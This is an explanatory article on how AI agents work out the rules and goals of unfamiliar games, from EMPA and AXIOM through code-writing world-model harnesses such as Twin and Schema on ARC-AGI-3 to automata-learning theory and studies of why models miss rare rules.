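In Wolpert's theorem, learning is impossible when equal probabilities cover every possible target. EMPA can still learn because it assigns equal probabilities only to games that its language can describe, and that language requires all objects of one kind to behave alike. Ten kinds of object make 45 pairs of different kinds, so a few dozen well-chosen collisions can reveal most of the rules. If a later collision contradicts a rule, EMPA adds a condition, such as requiring the player to have a key before a door opens.

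EMPA explores by planning to bring together kinds of object it hasn't yet seen touch. When it learns that it can remove one kind of object, it tries to remove every object of that kind, because that might end the game. To find a plan, it uses the most probable description as a simulator and searches through possible futures. It favours states that win, bring a relevant count closer to its target, or bring the relevant objects closer together. It replans if its own position, or that of a nearby dangerous object, differs from what it predicted.

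### How fast did EMPA learn?

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. All the objects were plain blocks in random colours, so neither people nor programs could recognise a key by its appearance. The researchers measured learning with the formula

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people in 79 of the games, and it did better than people in about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a later version of the 2015 Atari system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In the game *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and hadn't completed the others after a million.

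The comparison favours EMPA in several ways. Double DQN had to learn from pixels, while EMPA received a list of objects, their positions and their collisions. EMPA also had information about which object it controlled and which were walls. The games paused while EMPA chose its moves but kept running while people thought, and EMPA could use up to 24 hours of computing time per game. Most importantly, the researchers had written or selected games in the same language that EMPA used to describe them. They acknowledge that EMPA might not do as well in environments that fit its language less closely.

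EMPA needed planned exploration as well as a good language. When the researchers kept its language and model but replaced the planned exploration with partly random actions, it failed about as often as Double DQN. Many games require the player to do several things in the right order before anything informative happens, and random actions rarely produce that order.

EMPA lacked some useful human priors. People tend to assume that a game has one way to win, so they use the first one they find, while EMPA sometimes kept looking for others. But its explicit rules are one answer to Marcus's question about changing the goal. Tsividis and colleagues point out that a user could easily give EMPA a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible.

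### AXIOM: finding the objects in pixels

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that has similar priors but doesn't receive a list of objects. It builds its world model from four connected parts:

1. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third keeps a shared collection of simple movements, such as falling or sliding.
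4. The fourth learns which movement and reward to expect, given the object's type, the agent's action and the nearest other object.

Each part adds a new category when none of its existing ones explains an observation well. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge categories in the fourth part. If it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those events lets it predict the same result along the rest of the edge. AXIOM chooses actions based on the reward and information it predicts they will bring.

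The designers tested AXIOM on ten simple games, allowing only 10,000 steps in each. In six games, its average score was higher than both DreamerV3's and that of BBF, another data-efficient reinforcement learner. In *Hunt*, for example, it scored 206, while they scored 6 and 4. It tied with the better of the two in two other games. In *Cross* and *Drive*, its average was lower than both of theirs, although the designers write that it did at least about as well as both in every game.

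Two variations of AXIOM show how much particular assumptions contributed. Without merging, its score in *Hunt* fell from 206 to 48. When the designers set how close objects must be to affect each other, instead of having AXIOM learn it, the average score rose in nine of the ten games, but they had to choose the distance separately for each game.

AXIOM's designers also created the games, which contain single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. They acknowledge a limitation, which is that they engineered the core priors and the agent did not discover them.

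Both programs support Marcus's suggestion that the right built-in knowledge can make learning much faster, at least in games where that knowledge applies. They don't show that the knowledge has to be innate, since earlier learning might supply it just as well. Tsividis and colleagues say that systems with less built-in structure might reach the same performance, and they leave open where people's priors come from.

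Priors that suit one set of games can rule out the correct rules of another. In the four-by-four tile grid, EMPA's language could express the goal, because the player wins when the number of blue tiles reaches zero. But a click also flips the neighbouring tiles, even though nothing moves or collides. EMPA allows objects to affect each other only through contact, so it has no direct way to express this rule, however many clicks it observes.

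## How can an agent work out the rules of an unfamiliar game?

EMPA could learn only the rules that its designers' language could express. An agent in a truly unfamiliar game needs a language broad enough to express whatever rules the game has, and a way to find the right ones.

Suppose the agent keeps a log of everything that has happened so far. Each entry is a triple (*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is a situation, *a* is the action taken and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The agent has to find two functions:

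- T̂, its guess at the transition function, which must satisfy T̂(*s*, *a*) = *s*′ for every entry in the log
- Ĝ, its guess at the goal condition, which should be true of winning situations and false of all others

Every action produces an entry that can test T̂, but only a completed level gives a positive example for Ĝ.

### Rules written in logic

*Inductive logic programming* is a family of methods for learning rules written in formal logic. The learner receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples. It then searches for general rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

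Researchers had long used such methods on single games, especially chess, and had often supplied the difficult concepts themselves, such as whether a piece is in check. In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) used 50 games from a competition in which programs receive the rules of a new game and have to play it. Their learners instead received records of play and had to find the rules.

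In one record from Rock Paper Scissors, for example, player 1 chose stone, player 2 chose paper and both had a score of 0. The positive examples are that player 1 still has 0 afterwards, player 2 has 1 and the step counter has moved to 1. Every other score and step number is a negative example. The programmers supply the names of the players and moves, the facts about which move beats which, and the order of the numbers. They don't supply the concept of winning a round, so the learner has to invent it by finding that a player wins if their move beats the other player's. Only then can it state the rule that a winner's score goes up by one.

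For each game, the learner has to work out which moves are legal, what each move changes, what reward each player gets and when the game ends. Cropper and colleagues generated records from 1,000 games of random play. For every position, the records include all the legal moves, the rewards and whether the game is over. They give the learner much more help with the goal condition than a person would get while playing an unfamiliar game.

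| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every statement as true | 48% | 4% |
| Copy the majority of the five most similar records | 80% | 19% |
| Metagol, a logic-based learner | 69% | 34% |
| ILASP, a logic-based learner | 86% | 40% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. Copying from similar records beat Metagol on this measure but solved far fewer tasks perfectly, because it stores cases without forming a rule. Solving tasks perfectly matters for planning because errors accumulate over many steps. If a model predicts 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of going as predicted.

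The learners struggled partly because they started with a basic vocabulary. The competition's definition of the rewards in Connect Four uses 14 rules with 72 conditions, and relies on intermediate concepts such as a line. Without those concepts, it would need more than 400 conditions. On the tile grid, a learner that has only row numbers, column numbers and their order would likewise have to invent the concept of a neighbour.

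Newer systems do better on at least some of these tasks. *ALBI* (2026) reports that Popper, a more recent logic-based learner, solved all 30 tasks in one test. Only nine of them came from the game collection, so this result can't be compared directly with ILASP's 40%. Limits on the size and form of the rules also narrowed Popper's hypothesis space.

### Rules written as code

A language model can propose rules in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so designers don't have to choose a special vocabulary for each game. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code and text, it can suggest a concept like "neighbour" without building it from row numbers. A computer can then run the proposed code and compare its predictions with the log.

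WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) established the approach in which a language model writes a transition function and a reward function, then revises them when they disagree with what happened. WorldCoder keeps many versions of the code. According to *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), it uses a randomised method to choose which version to improve next, favouring those that already predict well or have had few revisions. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that WorldCoder also favours programs that predict the agent can reach a reward. If the agent follows such a program and receives no reward, it learns that the program was wrong.

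PoE-World (2025) divides the work among many small programs, called experts, and combines their predictions into a single probabilistic model. In a game with both tiles and a timer, one expert could cover the tiles and another the timer, so fixing a mistake about the timer wouldn't require rewriting everything. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both systems typically start from a description of the situation supplied by somebody else. They learn how the objects behave, but usually don't have to find the objects first.

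Lehrach and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to two-player games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote a Python simulator for each of ten games, including four the researchers had invented. It had five recorded games to work from. Each recorded move became a set of automatic tests, and the model revised its code until every test passed or it had used up its budget. A tree search then chose moves by running 1,000 simulations per move in the finished simulator.

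In nine of the ten games, this agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search using the true rules. But Gemini had been given written rules for every game, so it mainly had to translate them into code. Gemini had the same written rules and recordings when it chose moves directly, so the agent's advantage came from turning the rules into something a search could use. The experiment doesn't show that Gemini could have discovered the rules.

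Even translation was sometimes too hard. The card game gin rummy has a complicated, multi-stage scoring procedure. After 500 calls, the model's code for this game still failed roughly a fifth of the tests.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out a game's rules and goal without being told either. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), which launched the test on 25 March, reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and clicks on cells. Each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

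The designers tried to limit the knowledge players could bring to the games. *ARC-AGI-3* allows objects, basic geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals, all close to Spelke's core knowledge. It excludes letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore lack the specific clues that Dubey and colleagues removed from their game, but keep the general ones.

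Ten members of the public tried each game. The designers kept a game only if at least two of these people completed every level on their first attempt. The human score of 100% reflects this rule, even though many individual attempts failed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among everyone who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

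If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its score for the level is

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can think, write code and run simulations without lowering its score. Later levels have more weight, with level 6 counting six times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that misses only the last of six levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%.

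The games come in three sets, and scores on different sets aren't comparable. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and use different mechanics. A public score can also reflect what designers learned from the games while building their system. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released software that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

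At launch, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%.

### Twin plays a tile game

Skoutnev and colleagues built Twin, a harness in which a language model writes a program that imitates the game. One of the public games, called ft09, resembles the tile grid. Each card on its screen has a three-by-three pattern and up to eight tiles around it. The player has to discover that the tiles are clickable, that the pattern determines what colour each one should be, and that giving every tile its correct colour completes the level.

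The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the screen as 64 rows of 64 numbers. It writes a Python file with two functions. `step` takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid, and `goal_reached` takes a grid and returns true or false. Initially, `step` returns the grid unchanged and `goal_reached` always returns false. Twin then repeats this procedure:

1. **Log the move.** After each real action, the harness permanently records the grid before it, the action and the grid after it.
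2. **Repair the program.** The harness runs `step` on every entry in the log and reports any cells that differ. It allows no further actions until the program reproduces the whole log.
3. **Search inside the program.** A search tries sequences of actions in the program, shortest first, until `goal_reached` returns true.
4. **Carry out the plan.** The harness sends the actions to the real game one at a time and compares each new screen with the prediction. At the first difference, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns to the repair step.

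The search can't start properly until the model has a tentative goal. If the search finds no route to that goal, the harness searches again for reachable situations that look like progress, in which a colour disappears, a new colour appears, one small area changes in a burst, or much of the screen changes. If it finds none of these, it looks for the situation most different from the present one. The model then writes a version of `goal_reached` that describes the best candidate.

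This proposed goal must be false for every screen in the log, because the game replaces a winning screen with the next level before the harness can record it. If the proposal passes this check, Twin plans a route to the candidate and tries it. If the level ends, the proposal was right. If Twin reaches the predicted screen and the level continues, it rejects that candidate for good. If a screen along the way differs from the prediction, `step` contains an error and the goal remains undecided.

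In the recorded run of ft09, the model guessed the main rule from the opening screen. Before the first click, it had written that clicking a tile switches it between two colours, and the click did exactly that. The model's prediction was wrong only in two cells of a bar at the bottom of the screen, which shows how many actions remain, and it added a rule for the bar. Skoutnev and colleagues write that Twin learns every rule from interaction, but in this run the click only confirmed the main rule.

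The first level ended after four clicks. On the next board, `goal_reached` returned true although the board was unsolved, because the function matched the finished board of the first level but didn't capture the general condition. The model rewrote the function to require every tile to have the colour its card specifies.

Later levels introduced more colours, and tiles that also change some of their neighbours when clicked. Marks on these tiles show which neighbours will change. EMPA's language couldn't express this kind of rule, but it took only a few lines of Python. The program reads the marks, lists the neighbours and moves each one to its next colour. Some levels needed more than eight clicks, the limit of the harness's normal search, so the model wrote its own planner to calculate how many clicks each tile required.

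The final program had 305 lines. It did not predict the bar at the bottom, because the bar also changed between recorded moves, so the check against the log was exact for everything except that row.

Twin completed the six levels in 80 actions, compared with a human baseline of 208. Of the 128 actions saved, 39 came from the first level, which Twin completed in four actions against a baseline of 43.

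### How much does the harness contribute?

Twin averaged 93.3% across all 25 public games, completing 23 of them and 179 of the 183 levels. The two unfinished games seem to have scored higher than the official cap allows, and applying the cap would lower the average to about 92.7%. When Twin met a combination of screen and action for the first time, its program predicted all 4,096 cells correctly 79% of the time. Its first proposal for the goal was correct in 87% of the completed levels, though it used a great many actions on a few hidden goals.

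Skoutnev and colleagues compare Twin's score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol gets when it plays directly, but that figure comes from the semi-private games. Sol's score on the public games was 13.3%. Several teams have tested the same model on the public set with different harnesses, which makes a fairer comparison:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it supplies | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | the screen, and the model's own visible notes | 13.3% |
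| Basic with two memory settings | also the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and summaries of older history | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | files, and the ability to run code | 61.1% |
| Prime Agent | a running Python session that holds the history, and instructions that the model can rewrite | 78.3% |
| Twin | a compulsory program, with checks, search and goal proposals | 93.3% |
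| Schema | tools for writing, checking and searching a program | 96.7% |

None of these harnesses contains the rules of a particular game. But Twin contains advice about grid games in general, such as the five signs of progress, and its designers could examine the public games while they worked, so it may work less well on other games. An early harness from Duke University shows this risk. ARC Prize had it developed on a few public games and then tried it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game.

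Requiring a program may also matter less for stronger models. Prime Agent doesn't require one, yet it scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, slightly more than Twin scored with Sol. PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a complete log and lets it search the log with code, reached 94.6% with a budget of 2,000 actions per game. Some models using PRO-LONG wrote simulators without being told to, and one also started checking its simulator against the log.

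### Removing one part at a time

Schema is similar to Twin, but leaves more decisions to the model. The model chooses when to check its program, what to search for and how far ahead to look. Its program also has an internal state *z*:

(*o*′, *z*′) = *P*(*z*, *o*, *a*)

Here *o* is the current screen and *a* is the action, and the program returns the next screen and an updated state. The state records things the screen doesn't show, such as whether the player has already used a refuelling station. Twin's `step` function uses only the current screen.

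Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With Schema, it completed every game, using 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time. They used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games with the largest numbers of actions in their human baselines:

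| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No tool for checking the program against the log | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No halt after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Two levels help explain these differences. In one, the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors. The version with prose notes kept going back over the connection rules and took 1,219 actions, while the full system listed the possible arrangements in code and took 279. In the other, the version without search had to work out its route by hand, even though its program passed all 252 checks. It took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

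Removing the halt after a wrong prediction hurt performance the most. In one game, the program treated single-use refuelling stations as reusable. The agent continued for 42 actions after the first sign of this error, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan. This version scored lower than the one with prose notes, so an agent may be better off with no simulator than with one it keeps following after its predictions fail. But the experiment covers only one model and ten games, and the three middle scores are too close to rank confidently.

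Schema also worked on games that look nothing like coloured grids. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and very few lives. At medium effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 games and 96 lives without it. At maximum effort, the gap narrowed to two games, with 21 wins using Schema and 19 without it.

A rule written as code can also remain useful for a long time. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Astra discovered after about 2,600 actions that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later, Astra used this rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

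### From under 1% to 99.9%

Twin's and Schema's public scores come from games that people could study in advance, so ARC Prize's semi-private results are better evidence of how models do on unfamiliar games. With a minimal harness, the score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, reached 7.8% and 30.2% respectively. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

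Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. ARC Prize describes both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the visible notes a model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

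Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with an adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, however. The adapter helped Astra remember its own thinking but did not tell it how any game worked, so the model still had to work out the rules. Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

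Training may account for some of the rise. According to Zeng and colleagues, Astra's training data runs to April 2026, a month after the public games appeared, whereas Sol's ends in February. Astra could therefore have learned about the format and the public games from its training data. The semi-private games are unpublished and use different mechanics, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions to them.

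### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes came to resemble a program, though neither harness required it to write one. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, positions, controls and unfinished plans. In a public game with extendable coloured parts, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, a note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing.

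Other models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more precise. Unlike Twin's program, this shorthand can't run on a computer, so Astra had to work out the consequences itself. When ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could run code, it wrote programs to use as tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

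### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI might eventually solve the games, but expected it to still need much more exploration than a person. Astra's results contradicted this. Its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

Marcus's claim that people can quickly learn the rules of a new game but programs cannot is no longer true for games of this kind. However, Astra was not a blank slate, because it had an enormous amount of pretraining before it played them.

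The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and the score doesn't account for the time or money spent on thinking. Twin spent an average of 3.7 hours on each public game, while the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

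## When does play reveal the true rules, and when does it mislead?

An agent that plays a game decides what it will see next, and can press a key just to find out what the key does. Computer scientists call this *active* learning. In *passive* learning, the agent has only recordings of other people's games, so it sees only what those players tried. For one simple kind of machine, computer scientists know how large the difference is between the two.

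### A door that counts

Suppose a door has one button and is open only when someone has pressed it 2, 5, 8 times and so on. A machine with three states can control the door. It starts in the first state, and each press moves it to the next state, or from the last state back to the first. The door is open only in the last state. Machines like this, with a fixed number of states and fixed moves between them, are called *finite automata*.

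In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata by asking questions. The most efficient methods in use still follow her approach, according to the survey article *Model Learning*. L* asks two kinds of question:

- A *membership query* asks what the machine does after a particular sequence of actions from the start, for example whether the door is open after four presses.
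- An *equivalence query* proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a sequence for which the proposed machine gives the wrong result.

L* learns the door in four steps:

1. It asks about zero presses and one press. The door is closed both times, so L* has no reason to tell these situations apart. It proposes a machine with one state, in which the door never opens.
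2. The reply is a counterexample: two presses open the door. L* records this and asks about three presses, which leave the door closed.
3. L* has been treating zero presses and one press as the same state. But another press opens the door after one press and not after zero, so they must be different states.
4. L* turns this difference into a new test, whether the door is open after one more press, and applies it to every row of its table.

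| Presses so far | Open now? | Open after one more press? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |

Zero, one and two presses now give different answers, so the machine needs three states. Three presses give the same answers as zero, so the third press must lead back to the start. L* proposes this cycle, which is correct. It used four membership queries and two equivalence queries.

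Two situations can look identical but be different, and L* detects this by acting in both and comparing the results. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives its running time as polynomial in the size of the machine and the total length of the counterexamples, so the time does not grow exponentially with either.

### Who answers the equivalence queries?

In an unfamiliar game, nobody will confirm that a proposed set of rules is correct. Experiments alone can't confirm it either, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of membership answers, according to a University of Warsaw lecture. The answers for zero to four presses also fit a door that is open after 2, 6, 10 presses and so on. Those five answers would be enough if the learner knew that the door had at most three states. Otherwise it has to keep pressing. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning*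 (2023) reports that practical systems usually replace equivalence queries with tests. Twin does something similar when it compares each new screen with its program's prediction.

Tests are a poor substitute for equivalence queries when the important sequence is rare. Suppose a lock opens only after the right six-digit code. An automaton for it needs eight states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to six, and one for a failed attempt. A learner that can only experiment may have to try nearly all of the million codes. An equivalence query would reveal the code at once, because any counterexample to "the lock never opens" has to contain it. But *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no learner can find every finite automaton in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone.

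### Learning from a recording

A passive learner can always build an automaton that fits its data by storing each recorded sequence as a branch of a tree, with the result at the end. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes this construction and notes that it doesn't generalise to new sequences. The obvious remedy is to find the smallest automaton that fits. In 1978 Mark Gold proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

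*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) cites a proof that even finding an automaton within a polynomial factor of the smallest size is hard. It also cites Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who showed that a fast general method for learning automata from random examples would break common cryptographic assumptions. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara prove in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) that finding the smallest automaton remains NP-complete even when the data come from one unbroken run with the result marked after every step.

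These results concern the worst case. Someone who watched another person press the door's button four times could fill in the same table as L*. But a watcher sees the entry that separates two states only by luck, while L* can query it.

### A rule that random games miss

Recorded games may also lack the one event that matters. Lehrach and colleagues built an agent that wrote a simulator in code and accepted it once the simulator reproduced some recorded games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) examined whether a simulator that passes such a check is good enough for planning.

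He used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, won by capturing the opponent's general. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 games between random players, or 2.5%. Stronger players reach the limit much more often. Without the tiebreak, 43% of games between tree-search players lasted 100 moves, compared with 3% of those between random players.

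Aguilar Martín then had two tree-search players compete under the full rules. When both planned with the full rules, the tested player won 49.5% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. When its model lacked the tiebreak, it won 40.4%. The difference, 9.1 percentage points, is the *play cost* of not having the rule. Yet the faulty model agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the positions its own search visited.

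If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, one random game misses it with probability 1 − *r*, and *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The expected harm from a check that uses *N* random games is therefore

harm = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*

For the tiebreak, this gives the following values:

| Random games in the check | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
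|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The probability of missing the rule is exact, but how much worse the agent plays without the rule is measured and depends on the game, the planner and its opponent.

Standard learning theory guarantees that about 240 examples are enough to choose among a billion rules, but only if later cases come from the same source as the examples. A planner breaks this condition because it searches for strong moves and so reaches positions that random players hardly ever see.

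Few rules may be both rare in random play and important to good play. Aguilar Martín looked for such rules in Connect Four and found none. The rules that strongly affected good play also came up in at least 12% of random games, so a check with 40 games would almost certainly catch them. In several other small games, every simulator that passed the check was also accurate in the positions the planner visited. For noughts and crosses, he confirmed this for all 5,478 reachable positions.

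### Seeing a rule without learning it

The formula assumes that a learner will learn any rule that appears in its data. Aguilar Martín found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini did not. He gave them written rules that omitted the tiebreak and records of 40 to 200 games, and supplied new games whenever they had to correct their code. None of the 120 resulting simulators contained the tiebreak, although it almost certainly appeared in the larger sets of games.

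He then noticed that the error messages had been cut short and left out the correct results, so the models had seldom seen the tiebreak in a readable form. He fixed the messages and ran 12 more trials, but again no simulator contained the tiebreak rule. In nine of them, the model fixed every error except the tiebreak cases. When he included the rule in the written instructions, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt. He concludes that these models translated rules into code but did not infer the missing one.

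The incomplete instructions may have contributed, since they gave the models a reason to trust the text over a few odd results. But they can't be the whole explanation, because when he withheld the rules altogether, the models failed to reproduce the game in all five attempts.

Twin and Schema did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where their language models worked out most of the rules without instructions. One likely reason is that they chose their own actions. After a surprise, an agent can repeat the action with one thing changed, a comparison that recordings rarely contain. An agent that acts on its plans also collects evidence in the situations those plans depend on.

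Competent play can reveal errors in a model that random play misses. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information, called Beacon, and a model of it with an error that made its player lose every game. Checking the model against 2,000 random games found no mistakes. When he replaced one of those games with one played by a competent planner, the check found four mistakes.

But that planner had the true rules, and an agent in an unfamiliar game does not. The agent will test the parts of its model that its plans rely on, but it may never test a rule that would make some neglected option attractive. For example, a player whose model treats a game that reaches 100 moves as a draw will try to avoid the limit when it is ahead, so it may not discover that reaching the limit would have won the game.

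Better evidence also wasn't enough for GPT-5.4 mini. In another trial, Aguilar Martín collected games played by a planner that used the faulty simulator and added them to the data over three rounds. The data eventually contained 11 examples of the tiebreak, but the model still didn't learn it. Twin and Schema used newer models and different games, so we can't credit their success to experimentation alone.

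### Is finding the rules the hard part?

An agent can fail at an unfamiliar game because it hasn't found the rules or because it can't use them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with 70 text games that hide both their rules and their goals. Each game shows a short string of characters, and the player acts by choosing one character at a time. The hidden rules range from voles running away from beetles to lilies growing only on the graves of roses.

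Many of the games have a *creative mode*, a sandbox where players can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level. In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge but meets a barrier three times too wide for it. In the sandbox, the player can find out that standing on a particular symbol triples the bridge's length. The player then has to replan the main game, because they must first carry the symbol to the barrier.

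For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly all the difficulty of the games lay in finding the rules. It won 18 of the 70 games without being told the rules. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them. It also almost stopped using creative mode once it had the rules.

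Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without being given the rules. Taking the best model for each game raises the total to 57, but that includes only 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest tiers. More elaborate harnesses didn't help on these tiers. Prime Agent, despite its high score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness.

Those runs ended in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since won nearly all the public games at maximum effort, even without Schema. The public games are probably a fair sample, since Gemini won a similar share of the public and private ones.

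For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt. This shows that the games are solvable, but not how well people usually do, because Battleday and colleagues recruited keen puzzle solvers and counted a game as beaten if any one of them succeeded.

### Winning a level for the wrong reason

A hidden goal is like the six-digit lock because the player may get no useful feedback until it succeeds. Success can also mislead the player. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored under 0.5% on the semi-private games. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

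In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept its theory, concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Completing the first level had given it false confidence, because actions can succeed even when the reasons for choosing them are wrong.

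The most common problem in these attempts was that a model correctly identified a local effect but drew the wrong general rule from it, or none. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never worked out how to use them together to make the pattern. In cn04, Opus found the correct way to rotate and place a piece, then abandoned it to pursue an imaginary sign of progress at the top of the screen.

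Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the ball-and-paddle game Breakout. Pretraining had given the model many possible rules, but a slight visual resemblance led it to choose the wrong ones and waste actions testing them.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong explanation and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right explanation, but it kept considering others and didn't turn it into a plan. In ar25, for example, it identified the mirrored movement that the game depends on, then went back to comparing the game with Pong and Tower of Hanoi. An agent needs to commit to a theory long enough to test it, and to drop the theory when the test fails. Twin and Schema roughly enforce this by stopping after a wrong prediction.

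### Discoveries lost in the notes

A long game may exceed the amount of text a model can consider at once, so many harnesses replace older history with a summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what such summaries lose. He built 56 small text worlds whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one world, the player must set two dials to match the signals of two lamps, and a button starts a timer.

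An agent got eight attempts, or *lives*, in each world. The starting situation changed every time, so general rules carried over but memorised routes did not. Liu compared one agent that kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, it matched only two and a half to three lives. To find out why, Liu took the ten worlds in which GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most and varied what the agents received:

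| What the next life starts with | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent, with its whole history | 4.24 |

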